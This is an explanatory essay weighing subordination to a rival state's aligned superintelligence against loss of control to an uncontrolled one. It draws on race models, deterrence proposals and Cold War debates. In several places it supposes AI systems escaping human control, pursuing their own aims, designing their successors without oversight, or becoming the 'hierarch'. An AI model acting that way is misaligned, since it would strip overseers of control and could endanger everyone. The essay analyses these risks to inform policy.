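# How bad losing an AI race would be compared with uncontrolled superintelligence

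## What is being compared, and why restraint depends on it

Superintelligence is an AI system that greatly outperforms humans in almost every domain that matters economically or militarily. A state that built it well before the others might be able to dominate them, but a system that nobody could control might dominate or kill everyone. If a government takes both possibilities seriously and fears that a rival will get there first, its decision about its own programme depends partly on how much worse it thinks uncontrolled superintelligence would be than domination by that rival.

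The usual example is a race between the United States and China, in which each country faces the same question about losing to the other. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence, the step before superintelligence, when AI can do most cognitive work as well as the most capable people. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite the recommendation as a sign that many Americans believe a race is already under way. They do not think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence, and they warn the United States against provoking it.

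### Three outcomes

Suppose two states compete and one of them builds superintelligence. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint on whether a moratorium could serve a state's own interest, distinguish three outcomes. In a safe win, the state builds superintelligence first and keeps control of it. In a safe loss, the rival builds it first and keeps control. They call the third outcome catastrophe. A more specific term is loss of control, because the system pursues its own aims and no human group can stop it. The worst case is extinction.

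In a "safe loss", "safe" means only that somebody controls the AI. The loser may have to accept the winner's terms. This condition, called subordination, can range from lost influence to direct foreign rule.

Here, an "aligned" AI is one that reliably does what its controller wants, whether or not the controller's aims are good. It is therefore always necessary to specify whom an AI is aligned to. A superintelligence that faithfully served the leadership in Beijing would be a technical success and, for Washington, a safe loss.

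How bad a safe loss would be depends on how far ahead the winner gets. Much of the literature assumes a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on every other state. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, points out that conquest could still be dangerous for a state with such a lead. The leader would almost certainly get its way in any confrontation, but if some of the loser's nuclear weapons survived, the leader's cities would still be at risk, and it might decide that disempowering the loser was not worth the danger. He uses a separate term, overwhelming strategic advantage, for a lead that would let its holder win with almost no harm to itself.

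Others doubt that the decisive moment will come. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, written for a project at the research organisation RAND, Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to reach some fields long before others, so no single step would let one state impose absolute hegemony. If he is right, a safe loss would be more like falling behind in an important industry than being conquered, and a government would have less to fear from it.

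Scholars of international relations call the present system anarchy, meaning that no authority stands above states. Rendall and colleagues observe that a state with a decisive advantage could replace anarchy with hierarchy and put itself at the top. They add that a superintelligence that escaped human control "might itself become the hierarch". The losing state ends up subordinate in both cases, but the outcomes differ in whether the ruler is human and whether anyone survives to be ruled.

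### Two fears that recommend different things

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a rival's AI project threatens other states whether or not the rival keeps control of it. Losing control would put everyone's survival at risk, and a powerful enough AI under the rival's control would still put the other states' survival at risk. They expect threatened states to respond with sabotage, from covert interference with training runs to physical attacks on data centres. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

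Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate the dangers of a rival's dominance and of losing control of AI in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics. They argue that many ordinary military gaps are "costly but bearable", whereas a state with sole access to superintelligence could probably dominate its rivals completely. Promises of peaceful use would do little to reassure those rivals, and Russia would take no comfort in one from the United States. The most plausible path to dominance is to let AI systems design their successors at machine speed with very little human oversight, which is also a plausible path to losing control. If a state tried this, even its allies would have good reason to be alarmed.

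The allies are a useful case because they can have one fear without the other. An ally may not expect its partner to subjugate it, but a runaway system would endanger it as much as anyone. Roussel and colleagues make the same point when they call loss of control a public cost that falls on both the developer and the rival.

A government that fears domination by a rival can either build superintelligence first or stop the rival from building it. If that is its only fear, it has no reason to restrain itself except in exchange for the rival's restraint. A government that fears losing control of superintelligence also has a reason to stop the rival, but it has just as much reason to restrain its own laboratories, because a runaway system is just as dangerous when it is built at home.

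Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang can leave the two dangers unranked because sabotaging the rival's project would address both. Delaney doesn't need a ranking either. He asks whether China would resort to sabotage, and for that question it is enough that a misaligned American superintelligence would be "no better for China" than American dominance. How much worse it would be matters little there, but it matters a great deal when a government asks whether to stop its own project while the rival might carry on.

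The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* calls the situation in which governments answer no the "suicide region". In this region, Washington and Beijing both understand that the technology is unsafe, but each fears the other getting it first even more. A government can fear one outcome more than another because it would be worse or because it is more likely, and numbers help separate these two reasons.

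### A scale from 0 to 1

On a scale where a safe win is worth 1 and loss of control is worth 0, let a safe loss be worth L. A safe loss is then worse than a safe win by 1 − L. If L is 0.9, losing safely to the rival is a tenth as bad as losing control, when both are compared with a safe win.

Here is an invented example; the odds are for illustration and come from no published estimate. A government can concede, which means letting the rival go first, or it can race. If it concedes, the rival can afford to be careful and has a 90% chance of keeping control. The other 10% is loss of control, worth nothing, so conceding is worth

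0.9L.

If the government races, it has an even chance of coming first. Both sides now hurry, and whoever wins has only a 70% chance of keeping control. Racing is worth

0.7 × (0.5 + 0.5L) = 0.35 + 0.35L.

Conceding is better when 0.9L is greater than 0.35 + 0.35L, which happens when L is above 0.35/0.55, or about 0.64.

A government that sets L at 0.8 gets 0.72 from conceding and 0.63 from racing, so it should concede. One that sets L at 0.5 gets 0.45 from conceding and about 0.53 from racing, so it should race. The second government should race even though it thinks loss of control is twice as bad as subordination, measured from a safe win, and racing triples the risk of loss of control from 10% to 30%. So a government's decision to race doesn't show that it thinks subordination is as bad as extinction.

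The more likely racers are to keep control, the higher L must be before conceding makes sense. The threshold is about 0.89 if they would keep control 85% of the time and about 0.29 if they would keep it 40% of the time.

An L of 0 means that a government considers life under the rival's AI just as bad as loss of control. Conceding is then worth nothing whatever the odds, so racing is better if it has any chance of a safe win. Such a government would race even at a 99% risk of catastrophe. A negative L means that the government would rather have nobody control the superintelligence than have the rival control it, roughly the sentiment of the Cold War slogan "better dead than red". Conceding then looks worse the more careful the rival is, because care makes the rival more likely to stay in control of what it builds.

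Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, give an example in which L is effectively 0. The United States is on the brink of building superintelligence and believes it has a 90% chance of controlling the result. It also believes that if it abstains, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which would lead to either loss of control or Chinese military dominance. In the example, the United States treats those two outcomes as equally bad because it behaves as realists in international relations think states do, putting its own survival first. For such a state, total exposure to an adversary is already a worst case. The United States therefore builds, since it sees a 10% chance of the worst case if it does and a 20% chance if it abstains.

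That conclusion depends heavily on treating subordination and loss of control as equally bad. Suppose that China would also have a 90% chance of keeping control, a figure that Katzke and Futerman do not give, and that the United States values a world without superintelligence as much as a safe win. Abstaining then carries a 2% chance of loss of control and an 18% chance of subordination. If a safe win is worth 1, loss of control 0 and subordination L, abstaining is worth 0.8 + 0.18L and building is worth 0.9. The United States should therefore abstain if L is above about 0.56.

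Roussel and colleagues use a different scale, and the conversion is worth having. They give a safe win the value 1 and a safe loss the value 1 − W, where W runs from 0 to 1 and measures the winner's advantage. Loss of control gets −C. Shift and stretch this so that loss of control sits at 0 and a safe win at 1, and

L = 1 − W / (1 + C).

Even if the winner takes everything (W = 1), a C of 1 gives an L of 0.5, and a C of 9 gives an L of 0.9. A high L can therefore mean either that subordination is mild or that loss of control is so much worse that the gap between winning and losing looks small beside it. Roussel and colleagues insist on letting C exceed 1 so that their model allows an uncontrolled superintelligence to be worse than subordination to the rival. But L cannot be negative as long as C is not, so the model cannot represent a government that would prefer catastrophe to defeat.

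### When both sides can hold back

When one side concedes, only that side holds back. If both sides can hold back, each has to guess what the other will do, and game theory has two standard models of this problem. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. In a stag hunt, also called a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if it trusts the other to do the same, and to race if it does not.

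Katzke and Futerman think the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, which is how they get from the example above to an argument for cooperation. In their illustration, each side receives 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. In a prisoner's dilemma, the lone racer would have to get more than 10. Katzke and Futerman put its payoff far lower because they think even an unopposed race to superintelligence could lead to war, an uncontrolled system or the collapse of the racer's own political order. Which game two governments are playing depends partly on L, and formal race models show how.

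### Whose valuation

Giving each government a single L, as this section has so far, is a simplification. Delaney counts China as disempowered if the Communist Party falls from power entirely or if the country stops being a great power. The party's fall could be close to total ruin for its leader, while the party as an institution might survive the loss of great-power status. A family in Chengdu could conceivably come through either outcome with its life and livelihood intact, or could suffer terribly, depending on what the Americans did next. L can therefore differ for a ruler, a regime and a population, as it can for an American president, the constitutional order and a family in Ohio.

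L can also be judged from the point of view of humanity as a whole. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who thought it better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind by setting fire to the atmosphere with the first atomic test. Taken literally, that puts L at 1, or so near it that no prospect of victory would justify any added risk of extinction. Katzke and Futerman call the position extreme and say that their case for cooperation does not need it. But a less extreme argument also gives a fairly high L for humanity. Most people live in neither the United States nor China, and for someone in Brazil or Nigeria, a foreign power wins in either safe outcome.

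The value of winning also depends on who is judging it. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence that gave its owner a decisive advantage over other states would give the few people in charge of it the same advantage over their compatriots, making a successful coup far more likely. An outcome that the American state counts as a safe win might then leave most Americans under a government they could no longer remove. The difference between winning and losing would be smaller for them than it appears to the White House, and might be very small.

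The people who set policy have their own stakes in the outcome. Roussel and colleagues treat each state as one rational player, which they list as a limit of their model. Their example is the American party in power, which faces a presidential election every four years and may favour short-term decisions that go against the country's long-term interest. A population might be better off conceding even if its leaders, given their own L, would be right to race.

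## The case that life under a rival's aligned AI would be tolerable

The people of a losing state might reasonably put L fairly high even if they didn't think well of the rival's government. They would only have to believe that it would let them live and that, with an obedient superintelligence, it could keep them comfortable using very few of its resources.

### The losers would still be alive

Shulman and Armstrong (2011), in an early paper on AI arms races, single out an accidental AI disaster for special moral attention because it could cause human extinction, which would kill everyone alive and prevent later generations from existing. They argue that a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that killed billions would probably leave survivors who could rebuild, but an AI that killed billions probably wouldn't. The AI systems would continue to exist, perhaps without much of what makes a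 future worth having, such as play, love and happiness.

If a rival wins the race with an aligned AI, people survive and their lives can still improve. The regime might become less harsh, split or lose interest in policing private life. Governments can change course quickly, as China's did after Mao died in 1976. Within ten years, his successors had broken up the rural communes and let in foreign investors, so anyone who had written off the country's future in 1970 because of its leaders was badly wrong.

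To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that on the 0-to-1 scale life under the victorious rival is worth 0.3 and life under a reformed successor 0.9. An even chance of reform fairly soon would then raise L from 0.3, its value with no chance of reform, to about 0.6.

A winner might use superintelligence to prevent reform permanently, a case of lock-in. In Patel's podcast interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, Shulman lists both extinction and a dictatorship that bans all further change as states from which a society could not recover. But people would still be alive under the dictatorship, so L would depend on how they lived.

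### What a small share would buy

*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) describes a hypothetical economy so large that 5% of its output would give every human being $40,000 a year, along with futuristic healthcare and entertainment. For 7.6 billion people, the income alone would cost about $304 trillion a year, so total output would have to be about $6 quadrillion. That is 50 to 75 times world output in 2017, or roughly six doublings, depending on how one adjusts for local prices. Output per person has doubled about every 35 years over the past century, and at that pace six doublings would take about two centuries. The paper cites the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks that cheap human-level machine intelligence could double the economy every year, or even every month.

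Shulman makes a similar argument in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*. He says that if total wealth rose a hundredfold or a thousandfold and governments kept redistributing the same proportion as now, people would on average be hundreds of times richer. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggests that sharing 1% of world output might be enough for everyone to live in luxury.

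Whether 1% is enough depends on how far output rises. After a thousandfold rise, 1% would be ten times current world output. After a hundredfold rise, it would only equal current output, which was about $11,000 a head in 2017. That is far more than a subsistence farmer earns, but far less than a teacher in Ohio does. A "small share" would therefore beat present living standards in rich countries only if growth is at the high end or the share is more than token.

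Shulman acknowledges that the great majority of economists think growth is very unlikely to speed up even as much as it did in the Industrial Revolution. If they are right, there will be much less wealth to share. But a rival whose AI had done so little for its economy would probably find it harder to dominate anyone.

### What the ruler would give up

If a ruler wants to keep N people at a living standard that costs m each, and total output is Y, the share of output required is

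Nm / Y.

When output grows tenfold and people's living standard stays the same, the share of output needed to support them falls to a tenth of what it was. At some point it becomes too small for the ruler to notice. If he has a trillion dollars to spend on himself, giving up 0.1% of it, or a billion dollars, would probably make little difference to him.

Bostrom and colleagues apply this to foreign aid. If a state became so rich that 0.1% of its output could give everyone on Earth an excellent life, giving that 0.1% instead of nothing would matter enormously, but raising it to 10% might matter very little. They call this minimal generosity epsilon-magnanimity, after the Greek letter used in mathematics for a very small quantity. They argue that in a world of extreme abundance, raising the average level of altruism matters less than making sure it is not zero.

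They illustrate the point with a planner who cares mostly about cheap meat and slightly about animals. When the country is poor, the planner permits factory farming. As the country gets richer, even this slight concern eventually becomes enough to make the planner legislate against factory farming. A planner who didn't care about animals at all would never do so.

The illustration also shows a limit of the argument. Bostrom and colleagues have in mind values that compete with others only for resources and that nobody directly opposes. A ruler who is merely indifferent to the losers' poverty might relieve it once doing so costs almost nothing. But if he wants them to suffer, or sees their comfort as a threat, the expense isn't what stops him, so making him richer doesn't help. Bostrom and colleagues also recommend epsilon-magnanimity as something for policy to secure, rather than predicting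 that a winner would practise it.

### How close to victory a comfortable defeat would be

Even a generous ruler would probably leave the losers far poorer than if they had won. Whether that matters much depends on how quickly extra income stops improving people's lives.

Shulman imagines that a rich democracy could one day pay each person $100 million a year from land and natural resources. Suppose, for illustration only, that an ordinary citizen of a democracy would get that after a safe win and only the $40,000 basic income after a safe loss. Suppose, also for illustration, that life on $400 a year, about the least anyone could survive on, is worth no more than extinction. $40,000 is 6.6 doublings above $400, and $100 million is 17.9 doublings above it. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to a life, L is 6.6/17.9, or about 0.37. If each doubling adds only half as much as the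 one before, L is about 0.99.

Two assumptions that both count as diminishing returns therefore put L at opposite ends of the scale. The second seems closer to the truth for food, housing and entertainment, but it may not be for medicine. Bostrom and colleagues think superintelligence might soon lead to technology that stops biological ageing from limiting human lifespans. A foreign ruler who kept that technology from the losers would deprive them of most of the years they could have lived, however well he housed them.

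Power may also have diminishing returns. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that most people would much rather be sure of power over one life, their own, than have a 10% chance of power over ten people's lives and a 90% chance of none. If that's right, ordinary citizens lose little when their country stops being a great power if the new ruler leaves them in charge of their own affairs, but a great deal otherwise. Political leaders presumably value power over other people more than most of us do, which is one reason a government's L may be lower than its population's.

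### Whether rulers want living subjects

An uncontrolled superintelligence might have almost any goal. Shulman and Armstrong cite the argument that a wide variety of goals are easier to achieve with more resources and a good defence against attack, so a system could harm people without ill will, because they were using something it needed or might interfere with it. A human ruler would also want resources and security, but most human rulers also want there to be people they can govern, impress or convert, or who will remember them.

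They also share some human inhibitions. In Patel's interview, Shulman says that people on average are reluctant to use violence against one another or exploit one another. He attributes this partly to a long history of groups ganging up on dangerous individuals and killing them, which made trustworthiness an advantage. An AI has no such evolutionary history, though its developers can try to train similar inhibitions into it.

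Tyrants have overcome these inhibitions many times. The Khmer Rouge killed perhaps a quarter of Cambodia's population in under four years, but even that was far short of extinction. It's harder to say how reassuring such cases are, because every ruler on record has needed farmers, soldiers and tax collectors, and we have never seen how many subjects a ruler would keep alive if he needed none of them.

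### A future run by the Chinese Communist Party

Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, have applied these ideas to a world in which Beijing wins. In one version of the argument, average welfare under the Party might be fairly high, but the future would still miss most of the value it could have had, so an American lead is better.

The reasoning is broadly utilitarian, so what counts is how well lives go, and freedom and democracy have no separate weight. Anyone who values them for their own sake will think the outcome considerably worse. Governments watch what people say because they fear losing power. If everyone knew that nobody could overthrow the Party, and small drones could disable anyone who tried violence, it might tolerate protest and dissent that it now suppresses. The economy could also do better than it did under central planning in the past. A superintelligence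 might process information as well as a market does, and would probably at least prevent a blunder on the scale of the Great Leap Forward, the forced industrialisation campaign that led to mass famine around 1960.

Neither claim is well established. Authoritarian governments have rarely loosened control even when their power was secure, and freedom to complain is worth less when complaining can't change anything. The economic claim is easier to believe, since it only requires competent planning.

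The pessimistic half of the argument is that such a society might never discover its moral mistakes. Over the past few centuries, people have come to take the interests of peasants, women, ethnic minorities and animals more seriously, and much of that change came from open argument in relatively liberal societies. If today's moral views are still badly wrong in ways nobody has noticed, a society that permits unpopular ideas is more likely to find out. A Party state might give its subjects pleasant lives but lock in its current moral views. The example of Taiwan, a liberal democracy that shares much of the mainland's cultural heritage, suggests that the obstacle to moral progress is the political system rather than anything inherently Chinese.

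Both halves can be true because the first is an average over the people who exist, while the second compares the whole future with the best one possible. Bostrom and colleagues estimate that the resources humanity could reach in space might support something like 10^35 biological human lives, or 10^58 or more digital minds. Suppose that a government filled its share of the galaxy with happy biological humans and refused on principle to create digital minds. The average life would be excellent, but if digital lives matter as much as biological ones and could be equally happy, nearly all of the possible value would be missing.

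This lowers L only if the home side would do better. An American-led future might also neglect digital minds, keep factory farms, or settle early on a mediocre idea of the good. If Beijing would achieve 1% of the possible value and Washington 2%, L is 0.5, even though both would waste nearly all of it. The pessimistic half implies an L close to 0 only if liberal societies would capture most of the possible value, or at least many times more than the Party would. Three centuries of growing moral concern in the West are some evidence that they would, but that is a short record from which to infer so much.

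*Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a forum question from someone who is neither American nor Chinese, also drew conflicting answers. One reply argues that American productivity growth has mostly enriched the very wealthy for fifty years and that Beijing would be more likely to share the proceeds of AI. Another grants that Xi Jinping seems to believe in parts of the socialist ideal and has campaigned against inequality, but points out that he condemns "welfarism" and has been reluctant to support households in recessions. The same reply expects American policy to adapt better, because voters could change the government several times while AI transformed the economy. These are opinions, not evidence. Nobody in the exchange doubts that the winner could afford to be generous, but they disagree about whether it would want to be.

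### Offers to share, and how they look from Beijing

Abundance alone would not make the losers less vulnerable. Shulman tells Patel that a major power left out of an AI-driven industrial expansion would be "helpless" against one that had gone through it. He still thinks slowing down by a year or more would be a clear win for all the powers if it averted a 10% risk of catastrophe, and that good evidence of a high risk would make the gains from cooperation look larger relative to the gains from getting ahead. But a state that did fall behind would depend on the leader's goodwill for its safety as well as its income.

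Benevolent hegemony is dominance by one power that leaves others secure and better off than before. Two well-known essays from 2024 propose something like it, with the United States and its allies as the hegemon.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues in "Machines of Loving Grace" that a coalition of democracies should secure a clear lead in powerful AI, partly by keeping advanced chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use its lead to gain military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to more and more countries in exchange for supporting its strategy of promoting democracy. Eventually, even its worst adversaries would be better off giving up the competition and taking the same deal. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, describes a bargain with China more directly in "Situational Awareness". Once it was clear that the United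 States would win, Washington would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept rules on safety and on the spread of the technology.

Either offer might be very good for many people in China, since a cure for cancer would help them whoever invented it. The Party would have more reason to hesitate, especially over Amodei's offer, which would come from a coalition that was trying to spread democracy and had just gained the means to do it. Aschenbrenner's promise of non-interference deals with the Party's fear of losing power at home, but China would still stop being a great power.

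Both offers have a timing problem, because the winner makes its promise when it is about to become strong enough to break it. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin asks Shulman what would stop a country from changing a deal as soon as it had a decisive strategic advantage. They are discussing the Netherlands, an American ally whose lithography machines are essential for making the most advanced chips. Shulman thinks the Dutch should ask for assurances now, perhaps in a treaty, and build enough of their own expertise to check how American models will behave. He worries, for example, that a leading power could claim most of the resources in the oceans and in space, which no state owns, without invading anyone.

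If a close ally should want all that before it trusts the United States, China has reason to want much more. Binding schemes to share the benefits might provide some of it. Without them, a Chinese official considering Aschenbrenner's bargain is in much the same position as an American official would be if Beijing promised prosperity and non-interference once China's lead was safe, and few in Washington would rely on that promise.

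### How the United States behaved when it was dominant

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. It did not use the monopoly to conquer the Soviet Union or demand that Moscow disarm. In 1946 it proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would take control of atomic energy and the United States would eventually give up its bombs. Moscow refused, partly because the Americans would have kept their weapons until the controls were working. When Stalin blockaded West Berlin in 1948, the Americans and British supplied the city by air instead of forcing their way through.

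American decency probably explains some of this restraint, but attacking would also have been very difficult. The United States had few bombs for most of the period, the Red Army stood in the middle of Europe, and American voters wanted their soldiers home. A war to keep the monopoly could have killed millions. The owner of a superintelligence might face no comparable obstacles. Shulman and Armstrong argue that if an intelligence explosion, a rapid cycle in which AI systems design better AI systems, sped up progress enough, the leader could secure its monopoly with far fewer resources and far less loss of life than the United States could have after 1945. The nuclear case therefore shows that a dominant state held back when aggression would have been difficult and deadly, but it is much weaker evidence of how a state would act if aggression were easy.

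The occupations of Japan and West Germany are better evidence for benevolent hegemony, because the United States held power over defeated enemies there. In Japan, it imposed a constitution that gave women equal rights, carried out a large land reform and ended the occupation in 1952, though it held Okinawa for another twenty years. In West Germany, the Western allies let an elected government take office in 1949 and ended the occupation in 1955. American money helped both countries recover. Within a generation, Japanese and West Germans were richer and freer than before the war, and for most of those who lived to see it, defeat was nothing like extinction.

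That outcome came after American bombing had killed hundreds of thousands of Japanese civilians. Competition with the Soviet Union also explains much of American generosity. The first American orders for the occupation of Germany barred commanders from rehabilitating the economy beyond what the occupation required. Washington replaced them in 1947, after deciding that Western Europe could not recover without German industry and might turn to communism if it stayed poor. It wanted a strong Japan for similar reasons.

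Germany is an especially useful test because it had more than one conqueror. In the east, the Soviet Union dismantled factories, shipped them home and installed a one-party state. About three million people had left by 1961, when the East German government built the Berlin Wall to keep in the rest. How a safe loss turned out for Germans therefore depended heavily on which conqueror held their part of the country.

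Several things that encouraged American restraint might be missing after a race to superintelligence. The losers might have no rival power to turn to. The winner would not need their factories or soldiers, and it could garrison their cities with machines, so parents would not be pressing politicians to bring troops home. The remaining restraints would be the winner's own values and, if it were still a democracy, its voters.

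### Rulers who need nobody

Wiblin himself raises the main objection to the abundance argument, which is that if robots do all the work and fighting, people with power may have no reason to keep sharing with people who have nothing to offer.

Shulman thinks democracies would clearly redistribute wealth, because people who could earn little by working would vote for it. He thinks redistribution would also do less economic damage than it does now, because a state can charge for natural resources without discouraging anyone from producing them. He is much less confident about dictatorships. Norway and Alaska have shared their oil money fairly widely, while in some other oil states a small elite has stolen much of it. A dictator who no longer depends on his people for soldiers, police or taxes loses a practical reason not to impoverish, torture or murder them.

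The ability of soldiers and police to refuse orders has also protected the public. In Patel's interview, Shulman says that regimes have had to recruit their security forces from some wider population and keep them loyal, whereas people may be able to give an AI almost any loyalty they choose. In the second part of his conversation with 80,000 Hours, he warns that AI could replace the people who would otherwise decline to join a coup. Bostrom and colleagues likewise expect automated surveillance and security to help a regime survive without support from the public or the wider elite. Much would depend on whom the AIs obeyed. Shulman thinks they might answer to one ruler or to a larger body such as a parliament or a politburo, and that either arrangement could be very hard to change.

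This objection seriously weakens the optimistic case, although it doesn't prove that a ruler would let people starve. The ruler would have one less reason to share, but no new reason to be cruel. If sharing cost almost nothing, slight goodwill or a wish to look magnificent might be enough. States already support retired people, who neither work nor fight, and some do so without free elections. But those states still depend on workers, who would be angry if their parents' pensions stopped. The optimistic case therefore depends on the character of the ruler and of whoever comes next.

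Shulman mentions two other protections for people under bad regimes, international pressure and the right to leave. He suggests that a callous ruler might let people go because he would lose little by it. The Berlin Wall is consistent with this, because East Germany shut people in when it was losing workers it needed, and an automated state would not need them. However, both protections require other countries with some independence. If the winner has a decisive strategic advantage, nobody may be able to put pressure on it, and there may be nowhere to go that it does not control.

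His reassurance about democracies also depends on citizens being able to vote for their share, which the people of a defeated country couldn't do in the winner's elections. They would be more like recipients of foreign aid, and would have to hope that the winner's voters chose to give them 0.1% rather than nothing.

### Who the average leaves out

China has interned very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang and has jailed many of Hong Kong's democrats. A world run from Beijing could treat most people well and still treat its opponents this way. The effective-altruist argument for high average welfare allows for this. In that argument, the Party is expected to assimilate minorities, brutally if need be, but they would be a tiny proportion of the trillions of people who might one day live. That may be correct as arithmetic about the far future, but a government deciding for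 people alive now can't disregard minorities so easily.

Suppose 95% of a defeated population had lives worth 0.8 on the scale and the other 5% suffered so badly that their lives were worth −1. The average would be 0.71, which looks tolerable even though one person in twenty would be better off dead. In a country the size of the United States, that is about 17 million people.

The people with most to fear would depend on who won. If China won, they would be Taiwanese officials, exiled dissidents and Uyghur activists abroad. If the United States won and the Communist Party fell, some Party officials and security officers could face prison, or revenge from people they had imprisoned. In either country, the leaders who decide whether to race would probably be in more danger from a loss than most of the people they govern.

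## The case that subordination is as bad as extinction

During the Cold War, people argued over a similar comparison between Soviet rule and nuclear war. Some said "better dead than red" and others said "better red than dead." If annihilation replaces loss of control at the bottom of the 0-to-1 scale, the first slogan puts L below 0 and the second puts it above 0. Most of the philosophers who took part held more careful views than either slogan, and their reasons apply quite well to AI.

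### Russell and Hook

By early 1958, the British philosopher Bertrand Russell had told the American columnist Joseph Alsop that he wanted both sides to disarm under inspection. If the Soviet Union refused, he wanted the West to give up its nuclear weapons anyway, even if that meant Communist domination. Sidney Hook, an American philosopher and former Marxist who had become fiercely anti-Communist, attacked him that spring in *The New Leader*, a magazine of the anti-Communist left. According to the Russell archive's catalogue, BRACERS (2004), the exchange lasted until July, when Russell contributed "Freedom to Survive" and Hook answered with "Bertrand Russell Retreats".

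Russell thought an all-out nuclear war might well kill everyone, which probably overstated what the arsenals of 1958 could do. He thought Communist rule would be horrible, but it would leave people alive, and he didn't expect it to stay the same for ever. Conquerors had wrecked one civilisation after another, and people had eventually built something worth having again.

He had not always wanted to concede. A decade earlier, when only the United States had the bomb, he had suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control. The Harvard Crimson's *Distinguished Dissenter* quotes him explaining that he had always aimed to prevent a war in which both sides could cause worldwide disaster, and that this required different methods once the Soviet Union had caught up. He still ranked the outcomes the same way, but their odds had changed. The article also defends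 him against the charge that he favoured surrender, which his book *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare* never recommends.

Hook (1962), in *Partisan Review*, described the stake in the Cold War as people's freedom to choose their own way of life and say "no" to tyranny. He denied that survival was the highest value, and thought that people willing to risk their lives for freedom had the best chance of keeping both. He called it "patently absurd" to think that the only alternatives were nuclear war and surrender, since the West was then living with neither. He also warned that the West might end up "both Red and Dead". Communist states could fight each other, as Chinese and Soviet troops did on their border in 1969.

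George Kennan, the American diplomat who had framed the policy of containing the Soviet Union, drew similar replies when he told the *New York Times Magazine* that it was better to be "Red than dead". *Civil Defense* answers that Americans had so far avoided being either. *Liberty or Death* grants that a nuclear war would far exceed the limits of any just war, but objects that Kennan had made the moral choice easy by leaving out the politics.

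Someone could accept most of Hook's case and still think annihilation much worse than Soviet rule. Suppose that keeping the bomb brought a 5% risk of annihilation and otherwise kept the West free, while disarming ruled out war but brought a 60% risk of Suviet rule. If annihilation is worth 0, a free West 1 and Soviet rule L, then keeping the bomb is worth 0.95 and disarming 0.4 + 0.6L, so keeping it is better whenever L is below about 0.92. Even a person who thought annihilation ten times as bad as Soviet rule would then narrowly side with Hook. With a 20% risk of annihilation, the threshold would fall to about 0.67, so much of the disagreement was about how well deterrence worked.

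### Total rule and total destruction

The German philosopher Karl Jaspers came closer to treating the two dangers as equal. In a 1958 book known in English as *The Future of Mankind*, he argued that the atom bomb threatened life itself and that totalitarian rule threatened whatever makes life worth living. He thought people might one day be right to risk everything for a free life, because it was worth more than mere life, but he did not conclude that humanity should choose destruction. He hoped that facing both dangers would change people enough that they could avoid the choice.

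The argument depends most on the premise that life under total rule isn't worth living. Most prisoners in Stalin's camps evidently thought otherwise, because they struggled to survive. But they could hope to get out, and after Stalin's death most of them did. We know much less about how people would value their lives under a tyranny they knew would never end.

Critics of "better dead than red" also point out that risking death for freedom is different from choosing certain death. If a woman joins a resistance that is sure to succeed but carries a 10% chance that she will be killed, her choice implies only that she thinks occupation is at least a tenth as bad as death. She could put L at 0.9 and still join. Most people we admire for preferring death to slavery took this kind of gamble and hoped to live.

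She also decided only for herself, whereas a government that brings about extinction for the sake of freedom decides for everyone, including small children, people who would rather have lived under the tyranny, and everyone who would have been born later, and it leaves nobody to enjoy the freedom. Defenders of the slogan can rightly answer that surrender also decides for everyone, since later generations would be born into a tyranny they never chose. But those generations could at least judge for themselves whether their lives were worth living, and might find a way to change the regime.

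Russell's case depended on tyrannies ending, and Hook argued that a worldwide Communist tyranny might not. The resistance to Hitler had depended on countries that were still free or hostile to him, and after a Communist world victory there would be none. The regime would set up fake underground groups to trap opponents. If a real resistance survived, a government with a monopoly on nuclear weapons could threaten to destroy any community that sheltered it. People would then hand over the rebels for the same reason the West had disarmed, which was the belief that nobody could survive refusing.

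That was speculation about a world that never came about, and the Soviet Union lasted only another three decades. But Hook was already making the argument people now make about AI, that a new technology could stop a tyranny from ending in the ways earlier ones had.

### What the public told pollsters

During the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1961, when Moscow tried to force the Western powers out of West Berlin, Gallup asked people in Britain, "Would you rather be Red than dead?" *Time* reported that 31% chose Red, 21% chose nuclear war over Communist subjugation, and 48% refused to answer. About 60% of those who answered preferred Communism. *Time* called the question loaded, and the large number of refusals suggests that many respondents agreed.

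Americans seem to have felt very differently, although the evidence is weaker. *Better Dead Than Red*, an online exhibit from Cold War Civil Defense, cites a 1961 poll in which 82% of Americans preferred nuclear war to Communism. The exhibit doesn't identify the poll, so it is hard to know how closely the question matched the British one.

Differences in values may explain only part of the gap. Only 3% of Britons in Gallup's poll thought they had a good chance of living through an all-out nuclear war. Britain was small and close to the Soviet Union, so Americans in 1961 had more reason to expect their country to survive a war. An American who expected to survive could choose war without thinking death was better than Communism. Either way, people were comparing Communism with a terrible war, which is less bad than extinction, and they knew their answers would have no consequences for them.

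### Choosing between disasters without numbers

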